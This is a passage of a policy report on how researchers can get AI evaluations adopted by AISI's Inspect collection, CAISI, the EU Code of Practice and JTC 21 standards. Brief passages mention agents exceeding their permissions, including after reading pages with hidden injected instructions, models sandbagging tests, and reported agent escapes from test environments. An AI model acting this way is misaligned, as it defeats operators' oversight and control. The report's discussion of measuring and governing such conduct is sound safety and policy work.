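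### Inspect and its public collection of tests

The easiest way to make a test usable is to build it with software that the institute already runs. AISI's software, Inspect, gives a model a set of tasks, lets it use tools if the test requires them, and scores its answers. Inspect can also run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the agent's mistakes from doing damage outside it.

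AISI reports that Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, tried Inspect for three months, then dropped its own software and now builds all its new tests with Inspect. AISI also says that other government institutions, which it does not name, have adopted Inspect, and that more than 240 people have contributed to its code. AISI is describing its own product, but Apollo's switch is good evidence because Apollo is a specialist organisation that had already built its own software.

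*Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, lists the use of Inspect among the conditions for adding a test to AISI's own suite on autonomous systems. The document predates the institute's change of name. Somebody would have to rebuild a good test written in another format before AISI could add it.

Inspect Evals is a separate public collection of tests that run on the software. AISI founded it in 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and the Vector Institute in Canada. Generality Labs, a non-profit in London, now maintains it. It began as a set of examples and grew to more than 120 tests. The maintainers looked for tests that were hard for the strongest models, had clear scoring and came with earlier results for comparison. They preferred tasks for agents to simple questions.

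Outsiders used to submit the code of their tests to Inspect Evals, and its maintainers reviewed it at length. *About the Register* explains that this became unmanageable because tests needed conflicting versions of the same supporting software and the thorough review put contributors off. On 8 May 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting new code and opened a register, which lists tests that their authors keep elsewhere. Adding a test now takes four steps.

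1. The author builds the test with Inspect and publishes it in a public GitHub repository, with a file that lets others install it.
2. The author writes a short description file that gives the location, the tasks and the exact version of the code.
3. A program supplied by the collection checks this file and generates a page from it.
4. The author submits the entry for review. If someone else submits it, a reviewer first contacts the people listed as the test's maintainers.

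Automatic checks confirm that the file is in order, the repository is public, the stated version exists and no other test has the same name. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then reviews the code to check that each task exists and has both a dataset and a scorer, that the description matches the code, and that the code doesn't steal passwords or run a model's programs without isolation. According to Inspect Evals, authors can appeal against Claude's decisions, and a human maintainer can overrule them. This safeguard is especially important because people may later run these tests on Anthropic's own models.

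The review does not establish that a test measures anything important. A test with a wrong answer key could pass, because the code would run and the description would match. The maintainers also run quality checks, but most of these now only inform users and no longer keep a test out. Tests are therefore easier to list, and a listing is weaker evidence of quality. An author who wants an institute to trust the test has to supply the missing evidence, such as by having experts attempt the tasks and checking a sample of the scores by hand.

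Fixing the version makes results comparable, because everyone who uses the listing runs the same code, but it also means that a correction reaches them only after someone updates the entry. The older tests inside the collection follow stricter rules. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, only approved contributors may change the code of these tests, and anyone else who finds a fault reports it with logs that demonstrate the problem.

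It is hard to find out who runs a particular test. A funding appeal on Manifund mentions using the collection to check surprising results during testing exercises and to follow trends across tests. These uses fit an institute's work, but the appeal doesn't identify which tests any institute relies on. A test's inclusion in a collection that AISI helped to found doesn't mean that AISI runs it. It is better to contact the team that works on the subject and give them the cost and duration of a run, along with results on a few models they already know.

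### Planning for a change of remit

Both leading institutes changed their names and priorities in 2025. In February the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

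The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, with orders to focus on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and to assess foreign systems. Three months earlier, Wired had reported that a revised agreement for the institute's research partners dropped mentions of AI safety and fairness and included a request to reduce "ideological bias".

Both institutes gave much less priority to research on fairness and more to research on misuse. Britain's institute kept working on loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it, and the Alignment Project began after the institute was renamed. In the United States, the subject returned to official guidance under a different term. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the incident-handling practices of October 2026 define a "control incident" as one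 in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or oversight.

The definition excludes actions that an attacker induced, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. Suppose a group runs an agent 200 times and sees it exceed its permissions in 30 runs, 18 of them after reading such a page. Only the other 12 could count as control incidents under the American definition. Unless the group recorded the cause of each breach, it would have to repeat the experiment to report both figures. ExecutiveGov reports that members of a task group in NIST's consortium commented on the document before it was published, which gave outsiders a chance to influence it.

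CAISI has become harder to plan around since then. In October 2026 the administration was preparing to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites a report by The Information. Two White House officials had already helped to run the centre for six months. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a summary of the Associated Press story, says that one director lost the job within days in April and that the next resigned after a few months. A group whose only contact is the director could lose that contact twice in a year.

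Funding is somewhat steadier. According to Almeida, Congress gave NIST $45 million for AI research in 2026, in addition to CAISI's own budget, so a group that CAISI turns away may still find an interested team elsewhere in NIST. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, and incoming committee chairs have promised closer oversight of AI companies. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) considered it unclear what form AI policy would take, and a group would be unwise to budget for a new mandate before Congress passes one.

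Researchers can prepare for such changes if they describe their work by what it measures. "How often an agent exceeds its permissions" made sense to a safety institute in 2024 and makes sense to a security institute now. A proposal built around an institute's current slogan may need rewriting after an election. Planning a usable result every six months or so also gives the group something to offer another audience if the institute loses interest partway through. Some work can't be reframed for a security institute, such as a study of discrimination in recruitment, whose natural audience is now JTC 21.

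### Whether institutes depend too much on goodwill

Because institutes such as AISI rely on developers' goodwill, a developer can decide how long tests last and which version of an unreleased model the institute sees. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests run by the companies or by outside testers they choose. If that is right, better tests from independent researchers will change little, because the companies will still control when anyone uses them.

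"Entirely" goes too far, because CAISI has testing agreements with five large American developers, including the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that are still in force, and the government chose CAISI to do the testing. But the agreements are voluntary, and the government has already renegotiated the two older ones to match its new priorities, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. Under any agreement, an institute that wants access to a developer's next model also has a reason to be lenient about the current one.

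Defenders of the institutes can reply that developers have their own reasons to cooperate. Government testers know things about weapons and foreign hackers that companies cannot easily find out, and a developer that refuses may invite the compulsory rules it wants to avoid. This reply is plausible as long as the threat of such rules is credible. The threat became less credible in the United States when the president ruled out compulsory licensing, though the new Congress may disagree.

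The AI Office depends less on developers' goodwill, because the AI Act allows the Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and to appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers that refuse, by up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Research that needs access against a developer's wishes therefore has its best chance with the AI Office, but only if the Commission is willing to use these powers.

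A researcher in London or Washington can reduce the problem by designing a test that also works on released models. If the developer stops cooperating, the institute can still run the test on the day a model comes out.

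## Getting research into the EU Code of Practice

The Code of Practice describes much of what a careful provider does before releasing a model, which the AI Act leaves out. Outsiders could influence its wording while experts drafted it, from September 2024 to July 2025. Since then, they have been able to contribute more by working out what the wording requires in practice. The safety chapter depends on terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art", whose correct interpretation changes as research advances.

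### Drafting the Code

The AI Office organised the drafting and appointed independent experts to write the text as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, counts 13 of these experts.

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission noted that only eligible stakeholders who had signed up by 25 August could attend, so a researcher who first heard of the Code in September was too late for that meeting. A separate consultation drew almost 430 submissions. The experts used these in writing their first draft, which the Commission published on 14 November, according to its *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024).

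Participants could comment on each draft in working-group meetings or in writing, but the deadlines were short. The second draft appeared on 19 December 2024, with written comments due by 15 January. The third appeared on 11 March 2025, with comments due by 30 March (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Those 19 days were too few to design and run a serious experiment, so only groups that already had results could offer new evidence. The final text was due in May and came out on 10 July.

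By then more than 1,400 stakeholders had taken part in 18 meetings and sent over 1,600 responses, according to the AI Office's closing message, which the picture-industry association CEPIC reposted in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Providers had more contact with the drafters than researchers did. Besides the general meetings, providers had their own workshops with the chairs in each round. The chairs did not plan extra workshops for civil society until the third draft. IAPP reports that industry groups still found the Code too restrictive, while safety advocates thought the drafters too deferential to technology companies.

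### Submissions that drafters could use

The drafters received an average of more than 500 responses per draft and had a few weeks to process them. They could most easily use submissions containing something that fits into a code, such as a definition, an example for a list, a number or a condition for an exemption.

Suppose a testing group thinks companies give outside evaluators too little time. It would help the drafters by proposing a number of working days, listing past tests that needed that long, and describing the cases in which less would do. If it only stated the problem, the drafters might agree, but they would still have to decide how much time is enough, for which tests, and whether a small provider could manage it. The final text gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations.

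Researchers also had to write comments that would make sense without the draft's numbering. The third draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, and the final chapter has ten. A comment that read only "delete the second sentence of Commitment 9" was of little use once the drafters had merged or moved that commitment.

The chapter asks providers to report how far their security measures match international standards or other guidance. It names as an example of such guidance a report by the American research institute RAND on securing model weights. The report has reached the first level of uptake, citation, and arguably the second. But the Code doesn't require anyone to use it, because providers may compare their measures with other guidance instead.

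### How the safety chapter turns research into a duty

The chapter requires providers to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to evaluate a model, work out how it could cause harm, and estimate how likely and severe that harm would be. The same standard applies to elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. The chapter does not name the tests that a provider must run.

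The Code's glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available at the time. An outside group can therefore advance the state of the art without the providers' agreement, even though providers can decide among themselves what counts as best practice.

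The Commission uses "state of the art" differently in its standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, where the term does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. Suppose a university publishes a method that is better than existing ones at detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The university can argue at once that the Code's signatories should use the method, but a standards committee could reasonably wait until several laboratories had used it.

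Two further clauses help new methods get adopted. A signatory that relies on a particular method must record why it chose that method and show the record to the AI Office on request. A provider that kept using an older test would therefore have to explain why if asked.

The other clause concerns the Model Report, in which a provider explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. If the provider has reasonable grounds to think this explanation no longer holds, it must update the report and repeat its full risk assessment. Examples of such grounds include developments that materially improve evaluation methods or undermine the external validity of tests already run.

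For example, a provider might judge a model safe because it scored badly on written questions about growing viruses. If a university then showed that models with equally bad scores can guide beginners through the laboratory work, the provider would have a reason to reopen its assessment. The provider could object that the university tested other models, but the university could largely prevent that objection by including the provider's model in the study.

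All this gives new tests a firmer place in the Code than new safeguards. The chapter requires safeguards to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines to include best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. An introductory recital says that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, but a provider could argue that its case is an exception. A group with a new safeguard should also show that existing ones fail under attack, because the chapter requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust against jailbreaks and fine-tuning.

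Nobody keeps an official list of state-of-the-art methods under the Code. The provider first judges which methods qualify, and the AI Office can challenge that judgement. A paper that directly compares a new method with the methods providers already use will be far more useful in such a dispute than one that only describes it.

### Bringing a new danger to providers' attention

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Researchers need to show that a risk belongs in the assessment only if it is not one of these four, and Measure 2.1 allows other risks to be added.

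Under this measure, each signatory lists further risks that its model might pose on a large scale. In doing so, it must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the international network of government institutes. The signatory then examines these risks and decides which of them its model really poses.

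Suppose a group finds that AI agents from different companies, bidding in an electricity market, learn to push up prices during shortages. If the group only publishes a paper, a provider may miss it or may find it through a literature review, which the Code lists as one way to gather information. If the Scientific Panel repeats the finding in a public statement, every signatory has to consider it. The group should therefore send the panel the paper and a short account of the evidence. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as its vice-chair.

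Providers only have to take the information into account. A provider can consider the finding, conclude that its own model would not behave this way, and do nothing more. The group can make that harder by publishing a test that any provider can run on its own agents.

### Filling in an undefined term

The Code requires providers to give evaluators "adequate" access to a model but does not define the word, so the AI Office, the provider and the evaluator may each read it differently. A researcher can help by documenting what companies already do and what the best research makes possible, sorting this into a few levels of access, and saying which level the Code requires in each situation. This work doesn't require access to non-public models, and it can be finished long before anyone revises the Code.

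*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for outside evaluators and matches each to a standard in the Code's glossary. The researchers surveyed companies' published test reports, existing standards and the research literature, and consulted experts. They built the levels from three things that people tend to lump together as "access": what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

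| Level | What evaluators can do | What they are told | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, including a version without safety training; read its reasoning; switch filters off | Basic facts, such as the operator's standing instructions and the topics left out of training | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model and see how probable it considers each possible next word | Also how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
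| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Beyond the state of the art |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum under the Code and suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models. AL2 might suit a model with a large jump in abilities, and they think companies could provide it today. AL3 might suit cases where the decision to release depends on the test.

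The levels let evaluators make specific requests. A company can accept or refuse a request for AL2 item by item, whereas a general request for more access invites a long negotiation. How well the levels match the Code is less certain, for three reasons.

Charnock and colleagues took the time limit in AL1 from the Code, not from what companies do. They report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that no company appears to have given anyone more than 20 business days. AL1 therefore partly describes practice and partly interprets the Code, although the Code defines best practice by what providers accept.

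They also place AL2 at the state of the art largely because companies have granted that kind of access before. But the glossary refers to the forefront of research as well as technology. Researchers have used AL3 methods on open-weight models and found harmful behaviour that questioning alone had missed. An evaluator could argue that these methods are already state of the art, even though no company has yet let outsiders try them on a closed model.

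The third weakness is that the paper treats the Code as requiring "appropriate" access, which the glossary defines by the three standards. The appendix on evaluations requires "adequate" access, "including, as appropriate," the deeper kinds, so a provider's lawyer could argue that the three standards govern only the deeper kinds. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they could see only the access that companies had made public.

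The paper appeared in January 2026, and its one documented use came in April, when the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, cited it in comments on a draft EU regulation about how the Commission evaluates models. The institute wanted the regulation to list particular forms of access. The final text, Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, leaves the details to each decision requesting access. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, each decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, and the access must suit the aims of the evaluation. The officials who write these decisions could still borrow from the paper's access levels, but there is no evidence that the paper shaped the regulation. It has not yet reached the first level of the five-level scale with its intended audience, because the Commission did not cite it.

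Stelling and colleagues worked earlier in the process, matching each safety measure in the third draft to existing company practice. Such a study helps answer the complaint that a code is too demanding, since a company can hardly call a measure impossible if a competitor already follows it. It can also support a claim about best practice, which the final glossary defines in terms of what providers accept. However, a company's published policy shows only what the company promised, and one company's practice doesn't show that the others accept it or that it reduces risk. The drafters also later cut the number of commitments, so anyone using the study today must check each match against the final text.

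*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) applied the same idea to tests. It used several language models to match existing benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of risk, to find the ones that current tests neglect. A research group could choose its next project from these gaps, but it should first check a sample of the matches by hand, because a language model may misclassify a benchmark question.

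The European Commission's own *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers Commitment 8, on who in a company is responsible for managing risk. It examines the text's ordinary meaning, context and purpose, compares the result with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist. A group that wants the AI Office to use its reading of a term could follow the same structure, and a busy official would probably use the checklist first.

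### Appendix 3 as a specification for a test

Outside groups that build tests can treat Appendix 3 of the chapter as a list of requirements. It applies to the full risk assessment a provider carries out before releasing a model, and again when its reasons for calling the model safe no longer hold. Quicker checks during development don't have to meet these requirements.

| What Appendix 3 requires | What an outside group can supply |
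|---|---|
| Internal validity: the result is accurate within the test | Enough tasks and repeated runs, and a check that the model did not see the questions in training |
| External validity: the result says something about behaviour outside the test | A description of how the test differs from real use |
| Reproducibility: others get consistent results | Code and data that another team has already run |
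| Strong elicitation | A procedure that gets as much out of the model as a likely attacker could |
| Tests of safeguards under attack | Results after jailbreaking and fine-tuning |
| Enough time, usually at least 20 business days | A record of how long a qualified team needed |

Under the glossary, a provider may show reproducibility by releasing data and code securely to the AI Office, so a group can keep its test questions private if it lets the AI Office and a second laboratory examine them. Publishing the questions still has a practical advantage, because a provider can adopt a public test without negotiating.

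Researchers can also qualify as evaluators through their work on tests. Under the appendix, evaluation teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and having developed a published test that is peer-reviewed or widely used is one sign of this. Outside evaluators also need proper security arrangements and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see.

Independent outsiders, as well as the provider's own staff, must normally evaluate the model. One of the two exemptions covers a provider that looks early for qualified outside evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint any. The provider may go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of qualified evaluators therefore weakens the rule, and a research group that answers such a call makes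 the exemption harder to use.

The second exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the provider has already assessed. It applies only if the provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and knows of no change that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no more than negligibly higher than the assessed model on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities.

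This exemption gives benchmark designers an unusual responsibility, because a benchmark that is too small can let a more dangerous model avoid outside evaluation. Suppose the old model can solve 60% of all tasks of a certain kind and the new one 68%. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 6.8 percentage points:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 100) ≈ 0.068

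If chance affects the two scores independently, the new model will score no higher than the old one about one time in eight. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error falls to about 2.1 points, and this almost never happens. The Code directs providers to leave a safety margin for measurement error, and a group that publishes a benchmark can state how wide that margin should be.

### Revising the Code

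The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the safety chapter advised the Commission to review it regularly, such as every two years, with input from independent experts. They wanted emergency changes allowed only in very rare cases. They also asked the AI Office to issue guidance between reviews on how to comply as technology develops. On a two-year cycle, the first review would fall in mid-2027, so a group hoping to change the text should have results ready by early that year. Research that clarifies an existing term can inform guidance at any time.

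Since the drafting ended, the AI Office has opened other ways for researchers to contribute. The European Commission invited experts to a workshop on how qualified and how independent outside evaluators of the most capable models should be, which the chapter covers only in general terms. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that aims to apply the Code consistently, according to the European Commission. A researcher could ask a signatory to raise a disputed term there.

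The chairs also warned in July 2025 that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following frontier AI developments. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, and in November 2026 it presented a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the AI Act's advisory forum, according to Uuk. The office now follows the field itself, though outside groups may still notice a new method first.

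The number of providers a revised Code would cover is uncertain. The chairs drafted the chapter assuming that the systemic-risk rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might bring in hundreds of models within a few years and urged the Commission to update it. A test that costs €500,000 to run may be reasonable for the largest companies but ruinous for a small provider that has just crossed the threshold, so a cheaper version is worth offering from the start.

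### The first steps in enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had enforcement powers to request documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before an evaluation, which can extend to the model's source code.

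The AI Office began with written questions. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. That must be too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them.

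One set of questions covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. According to Mondaq, the other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Companies can be fined for misleading answers.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies answered the safety questions and that the office was still studying the replies in early November. On 6 November, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had been reporting incidents, as they must, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the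 press. Incident reporting has therefore only partly reached the fourth level of uptake, practice.

The questions about independent testing are the most promising part for outside evaluators, because providers now have to tell a regulator which evaluators they used. The replies are not public, so researchers can't yet tell whether providers gave evaluators 20 business days or five. The AI Office has also launched separate tools for complaints and whistleblowers. An evaluator whose access was plainly inadequate could try the complaint tool, and should keep dated records of what it asked for and received.

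### How far a voluntary code binds

Companies can comply with the Act without following the Code. Only cited harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, although *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that compliance with the Code does so.

In practice the Code may bind providers more than its legal status suggests. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, writes that the office now expects them to either sign the Code or comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, a company that refuses to sign still has to meet the Code's substantive requirements. Virkkunen told ECO that the Act itself obliges providers of very capable models to use outside experts for testing, but the Code sets out this duty in detail, with its two exemptions. If she meant this literally, the Commission already uses the Code to interpret the Act. She may have been simplifying for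 journalists, and a court could disagree with her.

The Code is weakest where its wording leaves the provider a choice. Outside evaluators had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic, a signatory, released in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared. This doesn't prove a breach, because the Code gives 20 business days only as an example of what is appropriate for most tests, and Anthropic may have considered the model similarly safe to an earlier one. The AI Office also had no power to fine anyone at the time. The same test period would be harder to defend today, because the office is now asking about outside evaluations.

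Whether the AI Office follows up on providers' answers depends partly on its staffing and partly on its attitude. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the office meant to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Pour Demain, a non-profit with a staff member who co-wrote the access-levels paper, judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. With too few people, the office can't examine every provider's choice of tests in depth. It can more easily ask all of them the same precise question, such as which access level their outside evaluators had, and researchers can supply such questions.

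## Writing for technical standards committees

JTC 21 first met in June 2021, and the Commission cited its first standard for the AI Act in October 2026. Outsiders can take part at several points, but the work is unpaid and the committee keeps its drafts confidential until they are nearly finished.

### The six steps of a European standard

Pouget and colleagues divide the process into six steps. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, control the middle of it.

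| Step | Who decides | What a researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The Commission, with EU governments | Argue for a topic through an organisation the Commission consults |
| 2. Drafting | Experts in JTC 21's working groups | Write text as an appointed expert, or give it to one |
| 3. Enquiry | National standards bodies | Comment on the complete draft |
| 4. Formal vote | National standards bodies | Persuade a national committee to vote no, or suggest small edits |
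| 5. Publication | CEN and CENELEC | Read the result |
| 6. Citation | The Commission | Send officials evidence of a defect |

The Commission's request determines what the standards will cover. The Commission released a draft of its AI request in May 2022 and adopted the request a year later, so outsiders had time to argue for a topic. CEN and CENELEC may also write standards without a request, but complying with these doesn't give a presumption of conformity.

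Drafting gives a researcher the most influence and takes the most time. National bodies appoint the experts who draft, so a researcher usually has to join a national committee first, which typically charges a fee. CEN and CENELEC don't pay experts for their time or travel. Experts must work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even if their employer wants something else. They try to agree on each draft unanimously and otherwise need consensus, so a few determined opponents can hold up a paragraph for months.

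Working through a stakeholder organisation costs less than joining a national committee. EU law recognises four such organisations in standard-setting, representing small businesses (SBS), consumers (ANEC), the environment (ECOS) and trade unions (ETUC). The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that all four follow JTC 21. ANEC has experts in every working group, and SBS leads the group that writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Smaller organisations such as Algorithm Audit and 5Rights also take part. A university team that has measured how recruitment software treats older applicants could offer its results to ETUC or ANEC, though it would then depend on them to argue for its findings.

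During the enquiry, national bodies collect comments on the complete draft, and anyone with an interest may send one. Different countries often want opposite changes. The working group can look for a compromise or reject a comment, at the risk of a "no" vote later. It may also delete the disputed passage, which can leave the standard covering less than the Commission requested. A researcher who wants a weak test replaced should supply a replacement that several countries could accept, because a comment that only criticises the test may lead the group to delete it.

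The last chance to influence a standard comes after it is cited, when the European Parliament or a member state can formally object that it doesn't satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. An outside group can't object itself, but it could give a government experimental results that justify an objection.

### Confidential drafts and ownership of the text

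CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the participating bodies. Experts may not reveal what a draft contains or how a discussion is going, so an outsider can spend a year on a problem that the working group has already solved or dropped. A researcher who joins the group learns what it needs but can't publish an account of its disputes, which is a sacrifice for an academic.

Outsiders can still learn a little from JTC 21's website, its public work programme, which lists the planned standards, and a free newsletter on AI standards coordinated by ETUC. Pouget and colleagues warn that the work programme's dates may lag behind the committee's confidential plans. It is quicker to ask a stakeholder organisation which problems lack a good method, since an expert can describe a technical need without disclosing a draft.

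Experts who contribute to CEN and CENELEC standards assign the two bodies the right to exploit their contributions under copyright. They may keep using their own text only if this doesn't harm the exploitation of the joint work, which CEN and CENELEC normally sell as a standard. A group that wants its method to stay free should publish it under an open licence before submitting anything.

### What a draft needs to pass the Commission's review

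The Commission will assess the AI standards with a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC, and researchers can use the same checklist when they write. A standard should be consistent with the law but should not interpret or needlessly repeat it. Its wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and verify compliance objectively. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources.

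In February 2025, about a dozen officials applied this checklist to all the drafts. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

A robustness test for recruitment software shows how much the wording matters. "The provider shall test the system on a representative sample of CVs" leaves almost everything to the provider. A usable version might tell the provider to draw 400 past applications at random, rewrite each without changing the applicant's qualifications, and report how often the system's decision changes. With 400 applications, the standard error of that percentage is at most 2.5 points:

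√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025

Two laboratories could run this test and compare their results, but the standard would still have to specify how large a change is acceptable, which is much harder. Pouget and colleagues point out that a food standard can set a limit for lead in parts per million because the field has long experience with its products. They doubt that AI experts can set similar limits for so many kinds of system, and expect AI standards to rely on expert judgement.

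That expectation fits poorly with a checklist that calls for objectively verifiable tests. Outside research could help most here, by showing which of these judgements a reproducible test could replace. For the rest, a standard could specify who should judge whether a remaining risk is acceptable, and when they should consult the people affected.

### The AI Standards Lab's catalogue

The AI Standards Lab, a small research group, tried to make adoption easy by writing text that drafters could paste into their own documents. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues ways that general-purpose AI can cause harm and measures that might reduce that harm. The entries cover training data, evaluation, AI agents, deployment, cybersecurity and effects on society. Koen Holtman, one of the Lab's researchers, also helped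 update the guide by Pouget and colleagues.

Each entry has a type, a title and a short description in the style of a dictionary or an introductory textbook. The first one, with its description paraphrased, looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Risk management measure |
| Title | Documentation of data collection, annotation, maintenance practices |
| Description | Developers can record in detail how they collect, label and maintain a dataset, how someone might unintentionally misuse it, and how they recommend using it. This makes the dataset's limits known in advance and helps people choose suitable data. |
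| References | Three works from the literature |

The Lab put the catalogue in the public domain, so anyone may copy or change an entry without giving credit. The rest of the paper is under a licence that requires attribution, which would be a nuisance in a standard. A committee would have to credit the Lab wherever it used a sentence, and CEN and CENELEC want rights that they can pass on to their national members. The disadvantage for the Lab is that a committee could use text from the catalogue without anyone noticing. The work would then have reached the second level of uptake, inclusion in a text, without reaching the first, which is citation.

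The entries describe measures but don't specify when anyone should use them. In the drafting rules for international standards, which CEN and CENELEC largely follow, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The catalogue's first entry uses "can". Experts who disagree about whether to require documentation may still agree on what documentation is, and a committee that wants to require it can change "can" to "shall". The Lab left the harder decision of whether to require each measure to the committee, which would need separate evidence on how well the measure works and what it costs. The committee would also have to define "in detail", because the Commission's checklist discourages wording that leaves the choice to the provider.

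The Lab wrote the catalogue's descriptions itself and avoided copying significant passages from its sources, because it could not release other people's text into the public domain. The Lab also mostly left out measures already covered by four international standards, including the main ones on AI management and information security. The catalogue therefore repeats little of those standards, but drafters who use it without them will miss some basic measures.

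Some measures are labelled "Experimental". Researchers have often shown that these measures have an effect, but know little about the drawbacks or still regard the method as research. Experimental work does not necessarily count as state of the art under the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC. A cautious committee can therefore use the label to skip these measures and leave them for a later committee to revisit when the evidence improves. The Lab did not label risk sources this way because it considers knowledge of them already part of the state of the art.

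Gipiškis and colleagues also designed their list of risk sources as a checklist to help safety engineers avoid overlooking dangers. They warn that the list is incomplete and doesn't rank the risks by likelihood or severity.

There is no public evidence that JTC 21 or the drafters of the EU Code used the catalogue. JTC 21 had little reason to use it, because its current standards cover high-risk systems and the catalogue is mainly about general-purpose models. The Code was a better match in subject, and also in timing, since its drafting began in the autumn of 2024. But similar ideas in the Code and the catalogue would be weak evidence of use, because both draw on the same research. A long passage with the same wording would be better evidence, because the Lab wrote the catalogue in its own words.

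The catalogue is therefore a good model of how to write for a committee, but it hasn't shown that committees adopt ready-made text. Drafters might use such text more readily if the Lab or someone else brought it to them while they were writing the relevant clause.

### What this kind of work costs

A 2023 job notice from the Lab gives a rough idea of the cost. The Lab offered analysts 25 to 35 US dollars an hour for 8 to 12 months. At 40 hours a week, pay would range from about $35,000 (1,390 hours) to $73,000 (2,080 hours) per analyst, though the Lab's analysts may have worked fewer hours. These figures exclude management, review by outside experts and the time needed to follow the committees.

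Six people wrote the catalogue. If all six had worked full time on those terms, their pay would have totaled $208,000 to $437,000. The real cost was probably lower, because several may have worked part time or as volunteers, but a funder who budgets for one analyst should not expect a catalogue of that size.

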